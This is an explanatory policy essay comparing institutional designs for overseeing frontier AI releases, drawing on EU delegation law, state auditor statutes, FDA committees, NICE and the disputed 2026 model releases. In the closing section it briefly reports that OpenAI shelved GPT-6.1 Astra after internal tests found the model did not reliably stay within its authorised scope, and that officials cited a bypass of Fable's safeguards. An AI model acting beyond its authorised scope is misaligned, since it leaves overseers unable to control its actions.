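The EU also limits how much power its institutions can give to an outside body. The rule comes from a 1958 case in which Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, successfully challenged its bill under a scheme that charged steel companies to subsidise imported scrap. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies in Brussels run the scheme. The court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined tasks whose performance it could supervise, but could not delegate wide discretion, because that would shift responsibility to people the treaty had not chosen.

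Later cases have loosened the limit but not removed it. In 2014 the court let the EU's financial markets agency keep an emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall), because the law set out in detail when and how the agency could use it. In 2024 the court ruled that a plan by the EU body that winds up failing banks gained legal force only when the Commission endorsed it.

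The EU therefore probably could not let its scientific panel ban any model the panel considered too dangerous. It might be able to let a properly constituted agency suspend a model that failed a named test by a stated margin. Somebody accountable would still have to choose the test and the margin, and they would soon be out of date if the legislature wrote them into law. The Commission could instead approve each new version of the test and margin on the agency's advice. It would then be responsible for the pass mark, and the European Parliament can vote the whole Commission out of office.

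## Can private bodies hold this kind of authority?

The two bodies that ran the scrap scheme in the Meroni case were private organisations under Belgian law. American states have begun to give private firms a formal role in overseeing AI, and some technology companies have set up their own overseers.

### Who audits the auditors?

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about firms that audit AI systems. Illinois had passed its own law in July, the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The final texts are in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

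| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Agency must write its rules by 2028 | 2029 | Audits from 2028 |
| Must developers have an audit? | No | No, but auditors who check compliance with state law must register | Yes, every year, for the largest frontier developers |
| Who approves the auditor? | A state agency, on expertise and independence | Nobody, because auditors only register | Nobody, because the developer chooses |
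| Who gets the audit report? | The law doesn't specify | The developer | The public, with redactions |
| How does an auditor lose its position? | The agency suspends or ends its designation | The agency strikes it off, after notice and a chance to contest | The developer hires someone else |

SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency designate auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they have shown that they can assess AI risks. A person, university, non-profit or company can apply, and applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft would have created a state commission to publish the standards. The signed law has working groups instead, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The verifiers will therefore have considerable influence over what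 counts as a proper test.

Their audits will have little legal force. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and no developer has to hire a verifier before releasing a model. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit done to one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can treat the audit as a sign of care and still find the developer liable. This limit protects the public, because if a good audit ended the lawsuit, a firm paid by the developer would in effect decide whether an injured person could claim damages.

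The agency still has to write the procedure for ending a designation. It must consider poor standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, missing records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on a verifier's integrity or competence. The list does not include passing a model that later does harm. Leaving out a single mistake is fair, since good testers are sometimes wrong. But a verifier's error rate would be the best evidence of its competence, and the law does not require the agency to track it.

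Under AB 1405, anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct on the agency's website. Few outsiders will know enough to do so, because the auditor only has to give its report to the company it audited. The auditor's own employees are more likely to know, and the law forbids the auditor from silencing them or punishing them for reporting. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The signed version only bars them from seeking one during the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

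Illinois goes further and requires an audit, but the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed a safety framework that the developer wrote. The developer must publish the report within 30 days and may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it describes what it removed and why. The state's Attorney General also receives only the redacted copy. Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine cannot exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue. An auditor that misses a violation faces no penalty under the act.

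The act also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer can still choose the most lenient auditor. Suppose a developer is violating its framework and can hire one of three firms, which have a 90%, 70% and 50% chance of noticing. If it knows these odds, it will hire the third firm and have a 50% chance of going undetected. If the state picked the firm at random, the average chance of detection would be 70%.

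TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" under the Illinois law, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet's objection has some merit, since the auditor has to decide whether a developer has "substantially complied". But the auditor's opinion can harm only the developer's reputation until the Attorney General goes to court, where the developer can dispute it.

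### What private bodies may do with federal power

No auditor in either state can keep a model off the market. The private body Hassabis proposes could do so once its tests became compulsory. Since the 1930s, the Supreme Court has dealt with whether the Constitution allows private bodies to hold this kind of power.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry's producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a new law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. Private bodies may therefore help an agency, as long as the agency keeps the authority.

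The Court applied that rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private company estimates how much the fund needs, and the payments depend on that estimate. If the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does nothing within 14 days, the estimate stands. The challengers said that the commission simply adopted the company's numbers. The Court upheld the arrangement six to three, because the commission appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can change its estimates. A private body's decision can therefore stand by default, at least when the agency controls that body closely and could have acted in time.

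FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of stockbrokers, lost part of a case about the same rule. In 2023 it tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, under a fast-track procedure that let the expulsion take effect before review by the SEC, which supervises FINRA. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington found this probably unconstitutional, because the SEC could not revive a firm that had already gone out of business. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion.

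An AI body's refusal to pass a model would fall between these two cases. The developer would survive, unlike an expelled brokerage, but it would lose sales from the first day, and its model might be out of date before an agency finished reviewing the refusal. Congress could reduce the legal risk by requiring a federal agency to confirm or reverse each refusal within, say, two weeks. The agency would need technical staff, because officials who cannot judge the evidence will tend to confirm whatever refusals they receive, and a developer could then argue in court that the supervision was a formality.

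A private body would probably not take model releases out of the president's reach, because government commissioners would have to supervise it. Alpine argued that FINRA's hearing officers use government power and must therefore be appointed and removable like government officials, a question the appeals court left undecided. But even if a private body's own members are safe from the president, he can very probably dismiss the commissioners who supervise it, as he dismissed Rebecca Slaughter. The private body would add a layer between him and the decision, which could slow political pressure or make it harder to see.

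### Binding rulings on posts, advice on everything else

A company can give an outside body power over itself without these constitutional limits, because it is giving away its own authority. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did this with its Oversight Board, launched in 2019 to review decisions about what users may post. Most of what follows comes from people with a stake in the Board. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) is by serving members, and Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* is by a founding member whom Meta chose.

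Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on whether individual posts stay up. For example, Meta removed a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, then restored it when the board overruled the removal. The board has made more than 200 such decisions. It has also made more than 300 recommendations about Meta's general rules, which the company may reject. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of them "either whole or in part", which would leave 75 or more that it has not adopted. Because that count includes partial adoption, a recommendation that Meta weakened a great deal may count as adopted.

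The binding power covers the smaller questions. Users post billions of items on Meta's services every day, so 200 rulings matter mainly as precedents, and Meta decides how widely to apply them. When Meta cut back its moderation in the name of free speech, the founding member publicly denounced the decision but had no vote on it. An AI company that copied the design could let outsiders rule on whether its model should have refused a particular request, but still decide for itself whether to release the model.

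Meta's Oversight Board makes the company easier to question. It publishes reasoned decisions, and a committee tracks what Meta does with its recommendations. The public has less control over the board itself. Meta chose many of the first members, the board now recruits its own, and no outsider can remove a member. Meta is also the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. A founding member says this has not compromised the board's independence, but Meta could let the funding run out by no longer contributing.

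Yoshino and Lemos propose that AI companies set up bodies with irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms, whose members the company could remove only for cause. The company would have to respond publicly to both rulings and recommendations. These bodies would resemble Yoshino and Lemos's own board with its weaknesses fixed. Irrevocable funding would prevent a company from cutting off its overseer's money, but an overseer that had become useless would also stay funded, and nobody outside would have the power to close it.

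### A trust that chooses the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors but does not itself rule on models or policies. Yoshino and Lemos report that its appointees now hold a majority on the board. Those directors could replace the chief executive or refuse to release a model. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company and would elect their own successors.

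The trust can therefore impose a heavy consequence on the company's managers, but it is much harder for outsiders to question the trustees. Yoshino and Lemos praise the trust as innovative but also write that it operates in "near-total opacity". Its governing agreement is not public. Trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who annoyed her colleagues would soon need their votes for another term.

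Shareholders can also override the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of them could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. If an override takes 85% of the votes, shareholders with just over 15% can protect the trust, but if it takes two-thirds, its defenders need more than a third. Without seeing the agreement, outsiders cannot tell how many investors would have to combine, or whether the trustees avoid some decisions because they expect to be overridden.

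Ministers who override a central bank answer to voters, but Anthropic's shareholders don't, and they mostly profit when the company releases models. A rule like Australia's would suit the trust. Shareholders could keep their power, but when they used it they would have to publish their reasons alongside the trustees' objections.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors raced ahead. The change concerned the trust's purpose, but the public could not require the trustees to say whether they agreed with it.

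Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance profit against the company's stated mission. Under the law of Delaware, where such companies commonly register, only shareholders can sue over that duty, and in a privately held company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. Someone harmed by a model could sue over the harm but not over how the directors balanced profit and mission.

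### An accord with outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an agreement at the White House. Its full title, according to MeriTalk, is the "White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". "SI" is the administration's new abbreviation for AI. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to AP. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary, and Trump called them "morally binding".

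Outside auditors could still be useful, because engineers would have to show their safety records to someone from another organisation and directors would find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them about a problem. But an auditor under a voluntary agreement depends on the company for its appointment, fee and access, and the company can legally ignore any failure the auditor reports. Illinois lets a developer comply with its law by meeting a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires equivalent independent audits. A voluntary promise would probably not qualify, so the Illinois audits should go ahead in 2028 whatever happens to the accord.

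Trump said in September that the government would look for "BAD" through the existing criminal and civil justice system, which mostly acts after harm has occurred. One existing law might allow earlier action against a developer that breaks a promise. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public, and a developer that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring its auditor might be doing that. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would decide whether to sue, and the president can dismiss him.

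## What has happened when other expert committees were given this weight?

The committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs cannot approve or block them. On the five-degree scale they are only heard, so their record shows how much influence advice can have without legal force. Researchers have found that the agency usually follows its committees' votes.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) uses the minutes of 409 FDA advisory committee meetings between 2010 and 2021. The FDA followed the committee in 262 (88%) of the 298 votes that could be compared with its later actions.

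Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because the committees and the FDA both say yes more often than no. In the 215 votes on new drugs that did not end in a tie, the committees favoured 69% of the drugs, and the FDA approved 63% within a year. If they had decided independently at those rates, they would have agreed 55% of the time, but they agreed 86% of the time.

Even so, the votes may not have changed the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may be predicting what the FDA was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may organise a committee to get the answer it wants. It could do that because it writes the questions and adds temporary members for particular meetings. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that half of the 1,315 participants at 88 meetings were temporary. A majority of temporary members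 agreed with the FDA's eventual decision at 87.5% of the meetings, and a majority of permanent members did at 80.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Stricter after one year, more lenient after several

The two main studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is more cautious than its advisers. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against the committee in 22% of them, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. Daval and colleagues found 25 cases in which the FDA went against a committee on a new drug, and in 20 of them it approved a drug the committee had voted against.

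The studies differ mostly because the researchers checked at different times. Zhang and colleagues followed each drug for a year after the vote. Daval and colleagues checked at one year and again in November 2022, and got opposite results at the two times.

| When the researchers checked | Committee said yes, FDA had not approved | Committee said no, FDA had approved |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 drugs | 8 of 66 drugs |
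| November 2022 | 5 of 147 drugs | 20 of 60 drugs |

The second row leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced. The FDA eventually approved nearly every drug its committees voted for and a third of those they voted against. Among the drugs it approved, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. A negative vote therefore often meant a delay, and in many cases new evidence may have appeared in the meantime.

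The FDA seldom showed the committee that evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs. The committee changed its vote from no to yes on six of them, and the agency approved all eight.

A failed AI test would probably work in a similar way, because a developer can train a new filter and resubmit the model. Fable returned 18 days after the government's order. An AI law could require the body that failed a model to test the repaired version too, so that an official could not accept the repair based only on the company's assurance.

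Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA was more likely to go against a divided committee. That is reasonable, since a vote of six to five is weak evidence either way, and it is a reason for an AI body to publish its vote margins. They found no measurable link between the FDA's departures from committee votes and conflicts of interest on the committee, statements from the public or media coverage.

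### Aducanumab

In November 2020 the FDA consulted a committee on aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed to be failing, then analysed the fuller data and found that patients on a high dose had declined a little more slowly in one trial but not the other. Ten of the 11 committee members voted against the drug, according to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.

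The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on a ground that the committee had not voted on. Under accelerated approval, the agency can accept a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For aducanumab, that measure was the clearance of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Most of the committee's votes had been about whether the trials showed that the drug slowed patients' decline.

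Several members resigned in protest. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called it perhaps the FDA's worst approval decision he could remember. Kesselheim, whose advice the agency had rejected, also co-wrote Daval's study, the main count of how often the agency goes against its advisers. The decision was shocking partly because such disagreements were already uncommon, as Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* explains. The agency agreed with its committees 86% of the time between 2017 and 2022.

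The approval did not end the dispute over aducanumab. In 2022 Medicare, which would have paid for most of the patients, limited its coverage to people in clinical trials. Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated and criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen, and in 2024 the company gave up the drug. Officials who publicly overrule experts can still fail to persuade others afterwards. The committee's vote had no legal effect, but everyone who had to decide whether to pay for the drug or prescribe it knew about the vote.

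An AI law could prevent ministers from overriding an expert body for a reason it has not had a chance to examine. Suppose the body finds that a model's filter fails, but a minister approves the release anyway because the developer has promised to watch for suspicious accounts. The promise might be a good reason, but the experts have not tested it. The law could require the minister to give the body a week or two to comment on any new reason before relying on it.

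### An agency that stops asking

The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in both 2020 and 2021. Since 2007 the law has required the agency either to send a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or to explain in its decision letter why it did not. Despite this duty to answer, the share of newly approved drugs that committees had reviewed fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021, according to RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval*.

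An agency can gain credibility by consulting a committee that will agree with it. Daval and colleagues note that the FDA cited supportive votes to strengthen its credibility when it authorised a Covid-19 vaccine for children. But after the vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose for the general population, the agency authorised one a few months later without consulting the committee again. If officials choose when to consult a committee, a high rate of agreement partly reflects which questions they chose to ask.

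The number of FDA committee meetings of all kinds fell further in 2025, to 14 from 38 in 2024, according to Lawrence (2026), *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. An FDA official, speaking anonymously on a call with reporters, said that the committees are costly and slow, and that their members don't do their homework and sometimes have conflicts of interest. Some former insiders agree that the agency held unnecessary meetings. But the official was using the call to criticise a company's treatment for Huntington's disease, and nobody could question him by name.

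The uncertainty also hurt companies. Sydnexis, which makes a treatment for short-sightedness in children, told Lawrence that the FDA had asked it in July 2025 to prepare for a committee meeting in September. The company spent millions of dollars on consultants and rehearsals. In August the agency said the meeting was unnecessary, and in October it rejected the drug.

The FDA has begun to publish its rejection letters, making it more open. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* quotes Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner, on why the letters cannot replace expert committee meetings. The agency uses the meetings to get advice before it decides, and the letters only inform the public of its decision afterward.

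The agency also followed its committees less often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that, by the investment bank Jefferies' count, the FDA went against three of seven votes, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. It approved two drugs that committees had voted against and rejected one they had supported. Seven votes are too few to prove much. If the true rate were still 16%, three or more departures would occur by chance in about one year out of 11.

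No FDA drug committee met between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. Meetings became more frequent after the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. In July a committee voted ten to three for RP1, a skin-cancer treatment, although the FDA's own reviewers had called its main trial "not interpretable". The FDA's deadline for a decision passed without an announcement, according to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust after*. A public meeting does not make the answer clear, but it lets patients and investors see when the reviewers and the outside experts disagree.

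Who sits on a committee matters as much as whether it meets. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new committee members, which career staff used to do. Also in July, a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids). *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) describes the vote as a victory for Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda and notes the lack of substantive evidence that the peptides work or are safe. Kennedy had already replaced the government's vaccine advisers.

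For an AI body, the power to decide which cases it hears may therefore matter more than how much weight its votes carry. A statute could send it every model above a published capability score, or let a few members put a model on the agenda themselves. The EU's scientific panel lets a few members do this when it prepares an alert.

### NICE and the price of a year of life

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has much more weight than an American drug committee. Its appraisal committees judge whether a medicine is worth its price, and the health service has to pay for any medicine they recommend, normally within three months.

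The committees compare medicines by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines how long and how well patients live. One QALY is one year in full health or two years at half of full health. If a new medicine costs £68,000 more than the existing treatment and gives patients two more QALYs, it costs £34,000 per QALY. NICE compares that figure with a threshold.

For about 20 years the standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000, and only NICE's board could change it. On 24 March 2026 ministers gained the power to set it, and they used that power at once. NICE now applies £25,000 to £35,000, so the medicine in the example would be inside the range instead of above it. NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, around 70 a year, and expects the higher threshold to add three to five more.

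In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the government argues that the threshold for how much to pay for a year of healthy life is a matter of public policy because it determines how much of the health budget should go to new medicines. Ministers may not direct any other part of NICE's methods. Experts estimate what a medicine does and what it costs, and an elected government sets the threshold. A legislature might want a similar division for AI, with experts making the findings and elected officials deciding how much risk is acceptable.

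One threshold covers all standard appraisals, so a minister cannot quietly favour one company. If he raises it to get one medicine accepted, he raises it for every competitor, and the health service pays for all of them. A published pass mark for AI models would have the same effect. A minister who lowered it to release one developer's model would have to lower it for the others, including foreign ones.

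The change has drawbacks. It came alongside a deal with the United States to remove tariffs on British medicines, according to pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point*. Ministers are entitled to consider trade, but that is not the job of NICE's committees. Unless the government provides matching funds, spending more on new medicines means spending less on other patients, who were not represented in the trade talks.

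The government consulted on the new power for five weeks and received 203 responses. About 40% of the written comments on its first question raised political interference. Three-quarters of respondents opposed a second change, which freed NICE from having to consult when a minister's direction requires it to change its methods. The government went ahead with both changes. It reasoned that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a number that ministers had already chosen. That is a reason to require ministers to consult instead, but they say only that they intend to engage "as appropriate".

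Businesses disagreed with most other respondents. Of those who said they were answering for a business, 89% wanted the ministers' threshold to apply to all of NICE's spending guidance, and 62% objected to limiting ministers' power to the threshold, mostly because they wanted ministers to control more. Companies that sell to the health service seem to expect better terms from politicians than from NICE. This matters for designing an AI body to resist capture, because a company may find it easier to influence the minister above the body than the body itself.

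### Does independence produce better results?

Aducanumab and NICE are single cases. Studies that compare many countries can test whether independent bodies do better on average, though it is hard to separate the effect of independence from the effects of other differences between countries.

Central banks have the longest record. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of slower growth. But the economist Adam Posen argued that the power of banks and other lenders could explain both the independence and the low inflation. Lenders dislike inflation, so where they are powerful, governments may protect the central bank and keep inflation low.

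In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that central bank independence explained little of the variation in inflation after they accounted for other causes, including openness to trade and political stability. Two 2010 papers by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan leave the question open. One pooled the results of earlier studies and found an effect, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. The other used data from more than 100 countries and found no general effect, only a significant one in a minority of them.

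Independent central banks therefore probably help in some countries, but how much they help depends on the country and on how researchers measure independence. A central bank can be legally independent while the government privately tells its governor what to do.

Hanretty and Koop (2018), in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, studied the competition regulators of 30 mostly rich countries from 2005 to 2014. They scored each regulator's legal independence, based on rules such as the length of the head's term and the grounds for dismissal. They separately scored its legal accountability to politicians, based on duties such as sending the government or parliament an annual plan, budget or report.

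The researchers measured quality using star ratings from a trade publication, Global Competition Review. The ratings combine a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, with the judgment of the publication's staff. The researchers controlled for each authority's staff numbers and legal powers, the general quality of its country's government, and a few other differences.

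An authority that was average in every respect had a 20% chance of getting at least four stars out of five. Moving it into the top fifth for independence raised that chance to just over 40%, a bigger increase than from hiring another 100 staff. Moving it into the top fifth for accountability cut the chance to about 12%. Hanretty and Koop found no evidence that accountability helped, or that it made independence work better by discouraging laziness, though they had expected both.

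The harmful effect of accountability is a problem for anyone who wants a body to be both independent and accountable, but in some versions of the analysis the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Authorities with more independence also did not have significantly less accountability, so the two qualities are compatible in practice.

More importantly, nearly everything the accountability score counted was routine paperwork. Hanretty and Koop suspect that such duties use up staff time, or that officials who must report to politicians start to anticipate what those politicians want. The score does not cover a duty to publish the reasons for a particular decision, which would let the public judge an AI body's refusal to pass a model. Hanretty and Koop also argue that some accountability is worth having even if it lowers quality, because these agencies make policy for people who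 did not elect them.

The ratings have weaknesses too. Only about one in seven of the experts the publication approached took part, and many of them represent companies under investigation. Some countries do not fit the average. Germany's authority earned up to five stars despite a low score for formal independence, while Mexico's had the highest independence score but only three stars. The US Federal Trade Commission had high independence and up to five stars, but the Supreme Court has since struck down its members' protection from dismissal.

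### What drug committees have that AI testers lack

The FDA's experience applies best to AI where it concerns how officials behave. Whatever the science, an AI ministry could also stop consulting its experts, change the question after they have voted, or pick members who agree with it.

The FDA's high rate of following its committees is a less useful precedent for AI oversight bodies, because the FDA's committees usually have much better evidence. By the time a drug reaches one, the company has tested it on patients, often with a comparison group, and has normally said in advance what outcome would count as success. An AI tester may have a few days with a model, no comparison group and no agreed measure of success. The tester can show that a model writes working attack code, but not how many extra attacks will follow from releasing it.

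Even drug committees struggle when the endpoint is new. On 30 April 2026 an FDA advisory committee considered camizestrant, an AstraZeneca drug for breast cancer. Patients in its trial switched to the drug as soon as a test found a certain mutation, rather than when the cancer grew, as is usual. *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* (McKenzie, 2026) reports a former FDA cancer regulator's view that the panel became fixated on whether patients lived longer. The company and the agency had both said at the start that the trial was too small to show that. The panel voted six to three against the drug. The same afternoon, it voted seven to one for a prostate-cancer drug whose application was more straightforward.

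Most AI evaluations resemble the camizestrant case more than the prostate-cancer one. Members would often disagree about what the test measures as well as about its result, so an AI body should expect more split votes than a drug committee. A minister could use a split vote as an excuse to overrule the body. The body could weaken that excuse by agreeing on the endpoint before anyone tests the model.

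Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so voters can see within a few years whether a central bank is doing its job, whoever sits on its committee. AI safety has no such figure. If an oversight body blocks a model, nobody will learn what the model would have done, and if it passes many models without a disaster, they may have been safe or the body may have been lucky. This weakens the case for giving AI oversight bodies a central bank's freedom from politicians, which is easier to accept when outsiders can measure the results.

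NICE's committees can compare a cancer drug with a hearing aid because they measure the benefits of both in QALYs. AI testers also lack a common unit that would cover both a theft from a bank and help for someone making a pathogen, so a minister could not set a single threshold for all dangers. The law would need a separate pass mark for each danger, and each could be disputed politically.

### Whom the public wants to judge AI

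People seem to prefer outside experts to the government or companies for overseeing AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey of American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, more respondents wanted independent experts to run safety tests on AI than wanted the government or the companies to run them. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked in 2023 who should be responsible for making sure AI is used safely, and an independent regulator was the most common choice.

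That is useful support for a technical oversight body, but people who want scientists to test a model may still want someone they can vote out to decide whether to release it. Surveys could separate these preferences by describing a model that fails one test but helps millions of people, and asking who should have the last word. The answer might also depend on whether respondents expect to agree with the experts, as it seems to for the drug companies that wanted ministers to have more control over NICE.

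## How would such a body have handled the disputed model releases of 2026?

In 2026, the US government and AI companies made three release decisions in which no technical body had a vote. In June, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then changed the model. In September, OpenAI decided on its own to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

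### Who decided, and on what grounds

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic said that day that officials had given only verbal evidence of the bypass, which consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Before the launch, American and British government testers, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

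The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It was therefore issued without a precedent for how strong the evidence had to be or how long such an order could last. Anthropic would also have found it hard to contest in court. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so if the order rested on that act, the company would have needed a narrower argument, such as a breach of the constitution.

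Anthropic negotiated instead. On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had satisfied officials. Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work beside the testers and a "significant compute allocation". The testers need that help, but it makes them partly dependent on a company they test.

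OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Fable order. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that only about 20 companies could use it and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which had asked for the limited preview. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default".

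CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a person familiar with the talks told Axios that OpenAI had a green light for a broad release. A White House official denied it, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that Trump's executive order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports both accounts.

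OpenAI released the model to everyone two days later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, but Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) does not describe them. The White House said the decision was OpenAI's, so by that account there was no government ruling to appeal. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's best models off the market.

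OpenAI alone decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders could not check those tests or contest the decision.

More is public about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The same month Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each company was judging its own models, and both may have been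 right. The government did review Astra before its release in September. Altman stressed that the review was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it", in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

### Amodei's federal agency

Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have each published an alternative to the industry-funded body that Hassabis proposes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The models would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. A government agency could run the tests or authorise and inspect private testers.

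The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, gives the details. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The tests concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, question its staff, and publish a review saying whether it agreed.

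The agency could then act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

The body could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

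Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei's plan as an agency that could block a release from the first day, but the framework offers blocking as only one of several options and suggests that governments might begin with something lighter. In one version, the agency would have to sue to get any remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, it might act first, but its measures would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

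Another optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would give the evaluator much of the power, because the agency could not block a properly tested model that the evaluator had found acceptable. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department could not have stopped Fable on 12 June unless Anthropic's own risk assessment or an evaluator had found a significant danger of catastrophe. The rule would have favored Anthropic in this case, but it would equally protect a competitor from an official who disliked it. It would also make the choice of evaluator crucial. The framework warns against "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

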